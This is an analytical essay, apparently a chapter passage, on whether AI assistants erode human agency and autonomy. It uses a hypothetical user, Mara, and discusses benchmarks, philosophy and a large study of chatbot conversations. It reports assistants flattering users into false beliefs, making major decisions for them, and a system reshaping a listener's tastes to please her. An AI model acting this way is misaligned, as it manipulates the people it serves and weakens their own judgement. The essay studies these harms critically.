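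Empowerment misses much of what people mean by agency. It leaves out skill, because the formula uses the best possible distribution of actions even if the agent could not work it out. A beginner and a champion facing the same chess position have the same moves available and so the same empowerment. The measure also leaves out what the agent values. A diner gets 3.17 bits from a menu of nine dishes even if he is allergic to all of them, but only 1 bit from a menu of two dishes he loves.

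The assistant would probably raise Mara's empowerment, since she can now ask for thousands of suppers she could never have cooked. If she said "whatever you think best" every night, her score would stay the same, because the measure depends on the requests she could make, not the ones she makes. It would fall only if she both no longer knew how to ask for anything else and whoever did the calculation removed those requests from her list of available actions.

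### Testing the assistants

Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, define human agency as a person's capacity to wilfully shape her future by acting in her environment. They chose six AI behaviours that they think support it, and tested 25 language models on 500 simulated requests for each behaviour.

| Behaviour | What a good answer does | Average score |
|---|---|---|
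| Ask clarifying questions | Asks for crucial information that the user left out | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | Respects an unusual value instead of steering the user towards money or another conventional benefit | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | Points out a false statement in a long paragraph | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | Leaves a major life decision to the user | 39.2% |
| Encourage learning | Guides a student without giving away the answer | 33.5% |
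| Maintain social boundaries | Declines to become the user's partner or professional adviser, and explains why | 33.0% |

One language model wrote the requests and another, OpenAI's o3, marked the answers. Each answer started with ten points and lost some for every fault it had from a list. In one test, a student asked for a hint, not an explanation, about why adding variables to a statistical model lowered a certain score. Claude 3 Haiku explained it in full and received zero points, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet received ten for an answer that proposed a small experiment the student could run herself.

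The results varied widely between companies. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at respecting unusual values. On important decisions, Anthropic averaged 59.5 per cent and xAI 17.8. Models typically expressed some hesitation about making the decision, then recommended a course of action anyway. Newer models were not reliably better. The latest ones asked far more clarifying questions, but Anthropic's scores for social boundaries fell from around 90 per cent with Claude 3.5 to between 12 and 24 per cent with Claude 4. Support for agency therefore seems to depend on what developers train for, rather than following automatically from greater capability. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about the assistants people use now.

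Sturgeon and colleagues discourage treating the scores as a leaderboard, and there are good reasons not to read them as amounts of agency. They asked 468 people to judge 900 of the answers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, o3's judgements scored 0.58 against the average human judgement, while individual people scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. People evidently disagree about what supporting agency looks like, and an experienced user may well prefer a quick guess to a clarifying question. Each test was also a single exchange in English, whereas Mara's habits formed over years. Most importantly, the benchmark measures assistants' behaviour but not its effects on the people who use them.

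It still helps in thinking about Mara. Her assistant would have scored badly on important decisions because it told her which job to take. Sturgeon and colleagues count this as a fault partly because they think today's models are not good enough to make such decisions in a brief exchange. That reason doesn't apply to an assistant as accurate as hers. But they also think a person has more agency when she is the ultimate source of her own actions, and this reason does apply, because an assistant can weaken her agency by deciding for her, however well it decides.

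### Obedient AI and shrinking aims

Safety researchers often aim for "intent alignment", where an AI does what its user intends. Mitelut and colleagues argue that this is not enough, and that intent-aligned AI will tend to deplete people's agency by design, even if it never lies or seeks power for itself.

Their argument starts from the fact that people's intentions can change. Imagine a listener who likes jazz, folk and opera, and a music service designed only to please her. Its jazz picks succeed slightly more often, so it plays more jazz. She comes to like jazz more as she hears more of it, which makes jazz an even safer choice. After two years she rarely thinks of opera, and she gives the service the highest rating. Nobody has stopped her from doing what she intended. But a person with one predictable taste is easier to satisfy than a person with three, so a system rewarded for satisfying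 her benefits from the change. Her approval doesn't correct this, because she judges the service by its results and her own feeling of control, and neither reveals the options she no longer considers.

Mitelut and colleagues say that an AI will produce this effect if some options are more rewarding or more likely to succeed than others and its recommendations affect how much the person values them. In their simulations, an AI could drastically change a simulated person's goals even when its influence on that person's values was ten to a hundred times weaker than other influences. The simulations assume that recommendations change values, so they show what would follow from that effect but not how strong it is in real users.

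The paper goes too far in calling this outcome necessary rather than possible. A system is under pressure to simplify people only if its training, or the company that chooses between versions of it, rewards keeping users satisfied over a long period. An assistant built only to answer the current request well isn't rewarded for making later requests simpler, though it might still narrow someone's aims by accident, as a friend with strong opinions can.

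As a remedy, Mitelut and colleagues propose making the preservation of agency a separate goal for the AI. They define a person's agency as the total value of the goals open to her, counting only goals that promote her well-being and taking into account how well she could achieve them. Unlike empowerment, this measure gives no credit for useless options. But the total can rise even when she loses something valuable. If painting is worth 6 to her and friendship 4, an AI that raised painting to 11 and ended the friendship would raise her total from 10 to 11. Mitelut and colleagues noticed this problem and added a penalty for goals that lose value, but their formula applies it by multiplying the value the goal has left. A friendship that has fallen to zero still contributes zero, so the total remains 11. Subtracting the lost value would work better, because the total would then be 11 − 4, or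 7, which is below the original 10 and would count as a loss.

Somebody also has to decide which goals promote well-being and how much each is worth. Mitelut and colleagues want AI systems to make more and more of these decisions, because people are poor at noticing their own loss of agency. That would delegate one of the most important judgements to AI. For example, a music service might push opera on a listener for the sake of her agency when she was simply tired of it.

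They also worry about whether people would still be agents if machines could predict their choices from records of their behaviour and brain activity. Prediction alone seems harmless, since a waiter who knows what a regular customer will order has not ordered for him. The customer loses something only if the food starts arriving before he has thought about what he wants, which is roughly what happens to Mara at supper.

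### When a tool is part of the person

All of this assumes we can tell where the person ends and the tool begins. Erler and Müller (2025), in *AI as IA*, describe the usual view that a calculator helps someone get a sum right without improving her mathematical abilities, because it does the mathematics for her. They note that one philosophical theory challenges this view.

The theory comes from Andy Clark and David Chalmers's article *The Extended Mind* (1998). They imagined Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address as readily as other people recall it. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so it is part of his mind. Clark applied the idea to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argued that humans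 naturally build thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that fears about AI resemble the complaint in Plato's *Phaedrus* that writing would weaken people's memory. He also thought people would have to learn when to trust their new tools.

On this view, Mara can still plan a route, but she now does it with a device, as people who can't do long division in their heads do it on paper. A critic who tests her without her assistant is like a doctor who takes away Otto's notebook and then declares him helpless. Mitelut and colleagues treat AI as an outside influence on human intentions, but if the assistant is part of Mara, its influence on her may be no more sinister than her own memory's.

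The reply is strong, but it doesn't cover everything an assistant does. Clark and Chalmers gave conditions for counting Otto's notebook as part of his mind. He always has it and regularly relies on it, he can consult it easily, and he trusts its entries without checking. He also consciously accepted each entry in the past, which is why it is there, though Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether this was essential. Mara's assistant meets the conditions about access and trust, but when it recommends a job, it produces something she has never considered, let alone accepted. If easy access and trust were enough, then whenever a husband believed everything his wife told him about politics, her opinions would be part of his mind, and it would be hard to say that anyone ever deferred to anyone else.

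For questions about agency, then, it seems reasonable to count a tool as part of a person when she can depend on having it, uses it without effort, and can direct and correct it according to aims she already has. A blind man's cane easily meets these conditions. Mara's route planner also meets them if she can tell a good route from a bad one and expects always to have the planner with her. The assistant that chooses her goals does not, because she has no aims of her own to guide her corrections.

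Testing Mara without her assistant is therefore still useful, even for tasks where it counts as part of her. She doesn't need to be able to do those tasks alone, but the test shows whether she knows enough to notice when the assistant is wrong.

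## Autonomy: whether decisions still express a person's own values

Autonomy means directing one's life by values and reasons that are one's own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) distinguishes it from freedom, which usually concerns whether people can do what they want rather than whether the wants are really theirs.

People get their language, religion and many of their tastes from others, so nobody could be autonomous if autonomy required values that no one else had influenced. Philosophers therefore try to explain how a value that came from outside can become a person's own. They also distinguish basic autonomy, which most adults have and which protects them from interference, from an ideal that few people reach. Mara clearly has basic autonomy, but she may be further from the ideal than she was five years ago.

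### Endorsing a desire

Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin started from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. If he smokes anyway, he acts on a desire he rejects. For Frankfurt, a person acts freely when she wants to be moved by the desire that moves her, and identifies with it wholeheartedly. Frankfurt was writing about free will, but other philosophers adopted his idea as an account of autonomy.

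Mara easily passes this test because she wants to follow the assistant's advice and, on reflection, is glad that she does.

Frankfurt's test may be too easy to pass. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* discusses Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife, who buys the clothes her husband likes, invites his guests and moves to a new city for his job. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she thinks they matter less than his. Andrea Westlund pointed out that she seems to identify wholeheartedly with her deference, so Frankfurt would have to count her as autonomous. Mara isn't putting a husband's interests ahead of hers, but she too is forming fewer interests of her own, and we can't tell from her contentment whether that matters.

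Another problem is that a hypnotist could implant both a desire and approval of it. And if approval makes a desire someone's own, we can ask what makes the approval her own, and so on without end. People also have traits that are plainly theirs but that they dislike, as a stubborn man may wish he were more flexible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*, Dworkin later stopped requiring people to identify with their desires, and required only the capacity to ask themselves whether they do. Mara certainly had this capacity in her first year with the assistant. It is less clear that she still has it in the fifth if, whenever she has a doubt, she asks the assistant whether to take it seriously.

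### How the desire arose

John Christman thinks a desire is authentic if a person could reflect critically on how she came to have it without feeling alienated from it. By alienation he means judging the desire negatively or reacting against it emotionally. For example, a man who discovers that he drinks a certain beer because its advertisements played on his loneliness may feel disgusted, whereas a woman who traces her love of the violin to her grandmother will probably love it all the more.

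Mara could apply this test unusually well because she can reread the exchanges that led to her aim for the next decade. She would find sincere questions, honest answers and no tricks. Christman would have to accept the aim as hers, unless she was dismayed to see how often she had given way in small ways.

Paul Benson objected to this kind of test with the example of an eighteen-year-old student. She has good marks and many friends, but she feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money trying to acquire it. She has absorbed the fashion industry's standards so deeply that she probably would not have resisted them even if she had watched them develop. Similarly, Mara now judges the assistant's influence partly by standards she learned from it.

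The objection is a good one, but it also applies to the way parents influence their children. We need a way to distinguish influences that improve people's ability to judge for themselves from those that weaken it.

### Skill at working out what one wants

Diana Tietjens Meyers treats autonomy as a competence made up of skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. Suppose a nurse notices that she is relieved whenever her shift on the children's ward ends. She decides that she doesn't have to be someone who works with children, and applies for a job in surgery. In Meyers's view, the authentic self develops as people use these skills, so the nurse was not uncovering a finished self that had been there all along.

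Meyers also distinguishes episodic autonomy, the ability to decide in particular situations, from programmatic autonomy, the ability to decide major questions such as whether to have children. Girls who grow up expecting marriage may handle everyday decisions shrewdly without ever seriously asking whether to marry. Mara can similarly send back a meal she dislikes, but she relies on the assistant for the largest questions in her life. She lost little if she thought hard about the next decade before asking it for a second opinion, but if she can no longer tell which answers would suit her, she has become less autonomous, even if the aim it gave her suits her perfectly.

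Subías-Beltrán, Pujol and de Lecuona (2025) apply a similar idea to machine learning in *Safeguarding Autonomy*. They treat acquiring the skills of autonomy as a stage before any particular decision, and ask whether people will complete it if more and more tools simplify their surroundings. They also distinguish people who have to rely on a system to avoid exclusion from people who rely on it passively, out of overconfidence or because they are tired of managing every detail. Their example of passive reliance is an experiment in which people trusted robots too much during emergency evacuations. Mara's reliance is passive too, though her trust is not misplaced. The paper is conceptual and does not measure whether anyone's skills have declined.

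Meyers doesn't think autonomy requires cool deliberation, though a critic might say she makes it sound like hard work. She can therefore accept Sarah Buss's point that people often express their deepest commitments when they act on a whim. A father who jumps up to dance with his daughter without thinking about it is still being himself. Buss's point doesn't do much to show that Mara's choice is autonomous, because asking a machine for a ten-year plan is hardly acting on a whim.

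### Autonomy among other people

Many feminist philosophers distrusted the ideal of autonomy because it seemed to praise the self-made man who needs nobody. Others kept the ideal but revised it. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar used "relational autonomy" for accounts that share the conviction that "persons are socially embedded" (quoted in *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy*). Jennifer Nedelsky wrote that what enables people to be autonomous is "not isolation, but relationships" with parents, teachers, friends and loved ones.

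Some of these philosophers think relationships cause people to gain or lose the abilities autonomy requires, while others think social conditions are part of autonomy itself. Marina Oshana argues that a slave cannot be autonomous, however well he reflects, because he has no real authority over his life. Joseph Raz similarly holds that autonomy requires an adequate range of options. Christman (2025) mentions in his notes that the social "scaffolding" of an autonomous life may include technology.

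On relational accounts, then, depending on an assistant is not a failure of autonomy. A shy man might use one to rehearse a difficult conversation with his sister, then go and talk to her. But an assistant can also replace the people who would have helped someone work out what she thinks and wants. If Mara had struggled with the condolence letter, she might have called a mutual friend, and the call might have changed how she thought about her own life. Westlund adds that people can autonomously accept even a subordinate role if they are answerable to others for their commitments. When her friend asked about the new job, Mara could defend her trust in the assistant but said nothing in favour of the job.

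The four accounts give different verdicts on Mara in her fifth year:

| Account | Test | Verdict on Mara |
|---|---|---|
| Endorsement (Frankfurt, Dworkin) | Does she accept her desires on reflection, or can she at least question them? | Autonomous, if she can still raise the question herself |
| History (Christman) | Would she accept the way she came to have them? | Probably autonomous |
| Competence (Meyers) | Can she discover, define and pursue what matters to her? | Less autonomous in major decisions if her skills have declined |
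| Relational (Mackenzie and Stoljar) | Do her relationships and surroundings sustain these abilities? | Depends on whether the assistant supports or replaces other people |

Stronger intuitions are unlikely to settle the matter. Khader (2020) describes how philosophers disagree about a woman who believes, after reflection, that wives should be submissive. Some conclude that a traditional life can be autonomous, while others reject any account of autonomy that allows this. It may be better to ask what we want the concept for. If we want to know whether others may overrule Mara, her own endorsement of her life should be enough to stop them. Competence is more useful for judging whether she has lost something, because she can endorse her life wholeheartedly while becoming worse at judging it.

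### Having agency without autonomy

A person can have either agency or autonomy without the other. Susan Wolf imagined JoJo, who grows up admiring his father, a sadistic tyrant, and adopts all his values. JoJo may make plans and carry them out ruthlessly, so he has plenty of agency. But Wolf denies that he is free, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. Even people who don't think autonomy requires good morals may doubt that his values are his own.

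People also commonly have autonomy but little agency. A tenant may know exactly why she wants to stay in her home but not understand the court forms that would prevent her eviction. An assistant that completes the forms gives her more agency without changing her values. If she asks it whether she should forgive her brother and follows its answer, she is still acting effectively, but the judgement may not be hers.

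### Evidence from 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, tried to find out how often conversations with AI put people's own judgement at risk. They defined a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that

1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgements are not authentic to her values, or
3. her actions do not fit her values.

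They give the example of someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a local forest. An assistant might lead her to believe that the area is degraded scrubland when endangered species live there. Or she might understand the forest's importance, but the conversation might pressure her into putting economic needs first without her noticing. Or she might keep her beliefs and values but, short of time, ask the assistant to write her public comment, which might not express her position.

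Researchers usually can't identify someone's deepest values from a conversation, so Sharma and colleagues looked mostly for disempowerment *potential*, meaning signs that disempowerment could happen. They compare this to a doctor's power over a patient. A doctor controls the patient's access to drugs and much of what the patient understands about the illness, which creates a potential for disempowerment even if the doctor always acts as the patient would wish.

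The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's consumer chatbot, from 12 to 19 December 2025. One AI model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Another stage grouped similar conversations and summarised them, so the researchers could look for patterns without reading users' messages.

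Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, severe reality distortion potential, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer, but each occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis. Vulnerability is not itself disempowerment, but conversations with vulnerable users were more likely to show disempowerment potential.

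The rates were much higher in personal matters. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, as did about 5 per cent of those about society and culture or health and wellness. The figure was below 1 per cent for software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all conversations.

In the summaries, some users had the assistant write every message to a romantic interest, including emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Others asked it whether they were in the wrong and whether their partner was manipulative, and accepted its verdict. One group consulted it before almost everything they did, with questions such as "should I shower or eat first". Users mostly asked for this direction themselves.

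Reality distortion is less relevant to Mara than the scripted messages are. It arose mainly because the assistant flattered users by agreeing with what they already believed, including beliefs about conspiracies against them, and an assistant as honest as Mara's would not do that. The scripted messages are much more like her letter of condolence. Some users who sent them regretted it, saying "it wasn't me" or that they should have trusted their own intuition.

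### Ratings and training

Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. It rose even within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it. The increase came after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was spread over several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in the chatbot. Or, as the models made fewer simple mistakes, users may have left fewer ratings about those mistakes, making personal conversations a larger share of the sample. The data aren't enough to tell these explanations apart.

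Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential of any of the three kinds. Approval was also above average when users showed signs of having adopted false beliefs, which suggests they had not noticed the beliefs were false. It was well below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values, which often included regret.

Developers often use people's ratings to train a preference model that predicts which replies people will like, then train the assistant to produce replies that this model scores highly. If people rate replies that decide for them higher than replies that ask what they value, this training can make the assistant decide for them more often.

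Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of Anthropic's preference models favoured disempowering replies. They created 360 prompts that invited an assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and had the model choose among them. When the model had more replies to choose from, its choices became neither much more nor much less disempowering. So it didn't favour disempowering replies, as users apparently did, but it didn't select against them either.

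### How much the study can show

The study is valuable because it covers a very large number of real conversations, but it mostly measured the potential for harm rather than harm that had occurred. Only 0.018 per cent of the December conversations showed signs that someone had acted against their own values, and 0.048 per cent showed signs that someone had adopted a distorted belief. The researchers found no confirmed cases of distorted value judgements in that sample. These figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets a message may never tell the chatbot.

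The researchers also looked at each conversation separately, so they could not follow anyone through months of delegation. All the data came from one company's product, and two of the four authors, including the lead author, work there. The company's own AI did the rating. More than 95 per cent of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is not a demanding standard on a four-level scale.

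The difference between potential and harm matters especially for Mara. The AI would probably rate her fifth year "severe" for action distortion potential, because the criterion is that a user hands over many decisions in different areas of life. Yet her beliefs are true and her actions may suit her values well. If so, Sharma and colleagues' definition implies that she has not been disempowered.

### Outcomes and abilities

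Sharma and colleagues accept this implication, writing that situational disempowerment concerns outcomes, not capacities. The person whose comment on the forest misrepresented her could have written a better one herself, but the misleading one was still submitted under her name. They also deny that deskilling is always disempowering. Someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS is not disempowered in their sense. A lost skill matters only if the person needed it to see the world accurately, to judge by her own values or to act on them.

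They are right about the stars, and about much of what Mara has given up. Forgetting the bus routes does not make her values any less her own. But abilities are harder to ignore when the decision is about what to value.

Suppose two sisters each decide to move back home to care for their father. One has spent a month thinking about what she owes him and what she would have to give up. The other asked her AI assistant, which had enough information about her to predict correctly that moving would fit her values. Both have true beliefs and act as their values recommend, so the three-part definition treats them alike. On Meyers's account they differ, because only the first has practised working out what matters to her. If their father recovers or becomes cruel, she knows why she came and can tell whether that reason still holds, while her sister may have to ask the assistant again.

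Sharma and colleagues could reply that their definition already covers this. They believe that people have to discover their values for themselves, and that an assistant may disempower them by substituting its own judgements, even with good intentions. If so, they would count losing the ability to discover one's values as disempowering. The reply is good, but it makes abilities more important than the slogan about outcomes suggests. It also means a study of single conversations can't detect the loss until it has led to a bad decision, and perhaps not even then.

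But competence alone is not enough. A thoughtful person who is very good at self-discovery will still vote against her values if someone has convinced her that the forest is scrubland. A complete account of autonomy has to include both the ability to judge and the accuracy of the information a person judges from.

### Koralus's dilemma

Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that people who avoid AI to protect their autonomy lose agency instead. Modern life presents people with more choices and questions than they can handle, so those who refuse AI while their competitors use it will become less effective, and may eventually lose faith in their ability to act at all. But those who rely on AI may lose autonomy as its framing and recommendations increasingly set their priorities, which he calls "autocomplete for life".

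In a later lecture for Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, he explained that the temptation keeps growing because people tend to gain more from AI when they hand it higher-level judgements. Giving it a broad goal often works better than managing every step.

Koralus points out that people partly discover their values by making decisions, so letting AI choose the means while people choose the ends does not always protect their autonomy. It works for the tenant with her court forms. But a couple planning a cheap holiday may realise, while arguing over the budget, that they would rather visit a parent than go to the sea. If an assistant had planned the trip, they might not have found this out.

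Koralus explains convincingly why means and ends are hard to separate, but his dilemma is much more serious in some parts of life than in others. A lawyer who refuses AI may lose clients to one who uses it, but people often lose little by refusing help with the decisions in which autonomy matters most. Nobody is competing with Mara to decide what she should want from the next ten years, so she could spend six months thinking about it on her own and lose very little agency.

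He also rejects the idea that a well-meaning AI should steer people towards what is good for them. He gives the example of a hurried customer who normally orders fish and vegetables from a food delivery app. A large banner shows what is most popular in his area, and the customer orders that for fear of missing out. The banner may be accurate and removes nothing from the menu, but it leads him to a choice he would not stand by if he thought about it. AI could do this in every area of life and differently for each person, so people would have no shared experience of it to discuss or challenge. They would also learn less from their own contact with the world, and so be less able to adapt when it changed.

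### An assistant that asks questions

Instead, Koralus wants AI to work more like a good philosophy tutor. Suppose a student believes that knowledge is justified true belief. The tutor asks about someone who looks at a stopped watch showing noon when it happens to be noon. That person has a true belief and a good reason for it, but doesn't seem to know the time. The student gives up his theory. The tutor raised the question, but the student changed his mind for reasons he accepts, so the new view is his own.

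Koralus's standard is "erotetic equilibrium" ("erotetic" comes from the Greek for questioning). A person's judgement is in equilibrium if she would keep it no matter which questions she considered from a suitable range. A tutor makes sure students encounter the main questions about a subject but doesn't push them towards his own answers, and is not disappointed if they disagree with him. Koralus thinks a personal AI could do the same for any subject. It would need strict privacy, and users would have to own and control it. They could also draw its questions from communities they chose to join, and competing suppliers would offer alternatives.

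If Mara's assistant worked like this, it would ask her questions instead of telling her what to aim for. It might ask which days of the past year she would have been sorriest to miss, and whether she would still want a promotion if nobody heard about it. She could then compare any later advice with her own answers.

Questions can steer people too, as Koralus admits. If an assistant asked everyone choosing a career how much they hoped to earn, it could influence thousands of them without recommending anything. He says that a philosopher seeks the truth while a sophist argues to win, and that no fixed series of questions distinguishes them. An AI would therefore have to seek the truth as well, and in his lecture he suggests that it may need some autonomy to do so. This is a demanding standard for a product, and users would find it hard to check whether it had been met. As an early sign that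 his goal is achievable, he cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with AI durably reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories. But a skilful persuader might have had the same effect, so the result doesn't show that the participants' new beliefs were their own in his sense.

People may not want such an assistant either. Sharma and colleagues found that users asked for scripts and verdicts and rated those conversations highly. A tired parent doesn't want a Socratic dialogue about supper, and Koralus doesn't think she needs one. If she has stocked her fridge carefully, she can eat whatever is there without further thought, because her choice would hold up if she questioned it. By this reasoning, Mara can keep her meal plans.

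But the same reasoning creates a problem for his standard. A judgement can be in equilibrium even if nobody has ever questioned it, so Mara's ten-year aim might qualify too. Whether it does depends on how she would answer questions about it. If she would pass each question to the assistant, the answers would reflect the assistant's views and reveal very little about her.

People may also come to depend on the questioner. Dworkin's later view requires the capacity to raise the question oneself, and someone who has an AI to raise it every time may stop doing so. Unlike a philosophy tutor, whom students eventually leave, an assistant is always available. Questioning by a machine therefore escapes the dilemma only if it makes people better at questioning themselves. Koralus reports no experiment on this, but researchers could give some people an assistant that asks questions and others one that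 gives advice, then take both away after a year and present everyone with an unfamiliar decision. If Mara were in the group with the questioning assistant, they should check whether she could think of an important question that it had never asked her.

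## Choice: how many options people have and who draws up the list

A person who is very good at working out what she values still needs options to choose between. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz included an adequate range of options among three conditions of autonomy. The other two, according to *The Promotion of Individual Autonomy in Environmental Ethics* (Davradou and Wood, 2000), are suitable mental abilities and independence.

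### The pit and the island

*Wokół wybranych wątków filozofii moralnej Josepha Raza. Część II* (Polanowska-Sygulska, 2025) describes two people Raz imagined, neither of whom has an adequate range of options. The Man in the Pit is stuck there for life with his basic needs met. His choices, such as whether to scratch the left or right side of his nose, are all trivial and affect only the next few moments. The Hounded Woman is alone on a desert island with a beast that hunts her. Her choices matter enormously, but she has to spend all her strength and intelligence on staying alive. Neither is autonomous, so counting options isn't enough. To be autonomous, people need some options with lasting effects, and they need to be free to think about more than survival.

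In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall supposes that a man has fallen into a pit by bad luck, and concludes that he cannot lead his life on his own terms even though nobody put him there.

Mara has many options and the man has no others, even though her choices look more like his every year. By the fifth year, she may be deciding between soup and fish while the assistant decides where she works and what she works towards, but she could still turn down the job tomorrow. Accepting the assistant's choices out of habit doesn't reduce her options, just as someone who habitually eats the same lunch can still order anything on the menu.

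That reply is weaker if Mara has lost the ability to use her options. Schmidt (2025), in *Do we have too much choice?*, counts something as an option only if a person is able to do it, and adds that people have more freedom of choice when they can find out what their options are. If Mara no longer knows how to look for a job or compare two offers, the vacancies are less open to her than they were. Wall also describes someone who gets the life she would have chosen, because she would have chosen it, but has no control over whether she gets it. He thinks she lacks something even if she is content. Mara still has control, because she can refuse any suggestion. Her situation is getting closer to the pit only to the extent that she is forgetting how to judge when to refuse.

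The Hounded Woman example supports the use of AI assistants. A mother with two jobs, a sick child and an eviction notice is in a similar position, because every decision she makes is about getting through the week. An assistant that handled the forms and appointments might give her the first free evening in months to think about what she wants. Delegation would widen her range of real choices, even if it later narrowed Mara's.

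### Mill on choosing as exercise

In the third chapter of *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill gave a reason for people to make their own choices even when others would choose well for them. He thought that perception, judgement and even moral preference are "exercised only in making a choice", and that, like muscles, they improve only with use.

Mill attacked the habit of following custom. He argued that people may have drawn a custom from too narrow an experience, or misread that experience. A custom may also suit most people but not a particular person. Even if it is good and suits him, he develops none of his distinctively human qualities by following it merely because it is the custom. Mara's assistant judges correctly and fits its advice to her, so Mill could not call the advice mistaken or unsuitable. He could still object that she does not exercise her judgement by taking it.

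Mill's "only" is too strong. Someone watching a trial from the public gallery may weigh the evidence as carefully as a juror, without having to decide anything. Still, a juror has a better reason to concentrate, and people who make decisions usually find out later whether they were right. Mill's claim is plausible as a rule about practice, but it needs to be tested separately for each ability.

*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* treats exercising the capacity for self-direction as part of autonomy, so a person who has the capacity but never uses it is not fully autonomous, even if their abilities never fade. On this view, Mara lost some autonomy the day she took the job on the assistant's word, whereas on Mill's view the damage appears only as her judgement gets worse. But nobody can think hard about everything, so both arguments need some way to tell which choices people should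 think through themselves.

### When another option makes things worse

According to Pomona College's *Dworkin on Choice*, Gerald Dworkin's "Is More Choice Better than Less?" (1982) challenges the common assumption that an extra option can't make people worse off, since they can ignore it if they don't want it.

Dworkin thought this was false. Comparing options takes time and effort, and people become responsible for what they choose. One of his examples, which Pomona College also discusses, is prenatal testing. Once doctors could detect Down's syndrome before birth and the law allowed abortion, having a child with the condition became more a matter of choice. Parents who would have preferred not to face that decision cannot avoid it, because refusing the test is now a decision too.

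In *The Paradox of Choice*, the psychologist Barry Schwartz argued more broadly that people with too many options waste effort, regret the ones they rejected, blame themselves for bad results, expect too much and sometimes fail to choose at all. He described a shop with so many styles of jeans that buying a pair became "a daylong project".

The evidence for this "choice overload" is mixed. Schmidt discusses two meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies. Scheibehenne and colleagues (2010) examined 50 studies and found an average effect of virtually zero. People did worse with more options in some studies and better in others. Chernev and colleagues (2015) proposed that overload is more likely when people have little time, must compare options on many features, find no option that is clearly best, are unsure what they want, or have to buy something rather than just browse.

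Schmidt adds that most of these studies concern shopping and measure how people feel soon after choosing. A man who spends an afternoon finding the right jeans can buy the same style for years. Similarly, working through a hard career decision may benefit someone for decades.

Chernev's conditions are more relevant to Mara than the average effect. Careers differ in many ways, there is rarely a clear winner, and people often have to choose before they know what they want. If overload happens at all, it is likely to happen in the large decisions that people have most reason to make themselves. That isn't a reason to give them fewer options or let someone else decide, since an assistant could sort 300 vacancies into eight kinds of work and let Mara explore them.

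Short lists can help too. *Right-Sizing Communication and Recommendation Set Size in AI-Assisted Search* (2026) models a user who must spend effort both explaining her preferences and examining the results. In this model, the best list is long enough to include something she would like very much, but short enough to be worth reading. Giving a longer list to a machine does not always solve the problem. In the simulated market of *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), AI agents that shopped on people's behalf made worse choices when they received more search results, and most of the AI models contacted only a few of the available businesses.

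A choice is mostly a burden when the options are much alike, the person already knows what she likes and little depends on the result. Schmidt's example is the fiftieth brand of bottled water. A choice matters more for agency when it determines which choices will be open later, or when the person learns what she wants by making it. The same choice can matter more to one person than to another. Deciding what to have for supper is a chore for Mara, but it may be a way for a new father to decide what kind of home he wants. Small choices may also matter together, as Tocqueville feared, even if no single one does.

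By this standard, Mara can hand over the choice of her meals without losing much, but not the choice of her aim for the decade. Schmidt adds that people typically underestimate how much they will change, which is another reason to be cautious about such long commitments. An aim that fits her values perfectly now may not fit them in seven years.

### Who sets the order

Having many options is of limited use to someone who hears about only three of them. Agenda control is power over which options reach the people who choose, and it can include power over the order of the options.

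Suppose three councillors have money for one project. They can build allotments (A), a bus shelter (B) or a car park (C), and they rank them as follows:

| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | A | B | C |
| Omar | B | C | A |
| Joan | C | A | B |

They vote on two projects at a time, and the winner is then put against the third. If the first vote is between A and B, Ruth and Joan choose A. Omar and Joan then choose C over A, and the council builds a car park. If the first vote is between B and C, Ruth and Omar choose B. Ruth and Joan then choose A over B, and the council builds allotments. The chair could also get a bus shelter by starting with A against C. Whoever sets the order decides the result, even though everyone votes freely and honestly.

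The chair has this power only because the group's preferences are circular, a possibility the French mathematician Condorcet described in the eighteenth century. If one project could beat each of the others, it would win in any order, and a chair who disliked it could stop it only by keeping it off the list.

Councillors who know the order in advance can also defend themselves. Ruth likes the car park least, so if she sees that a win for A will lead to C, she can vote for B in the first round, and B will then beat C. She can't defend herself this way when a project she has never heard of is left off the list.

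### The RAND model

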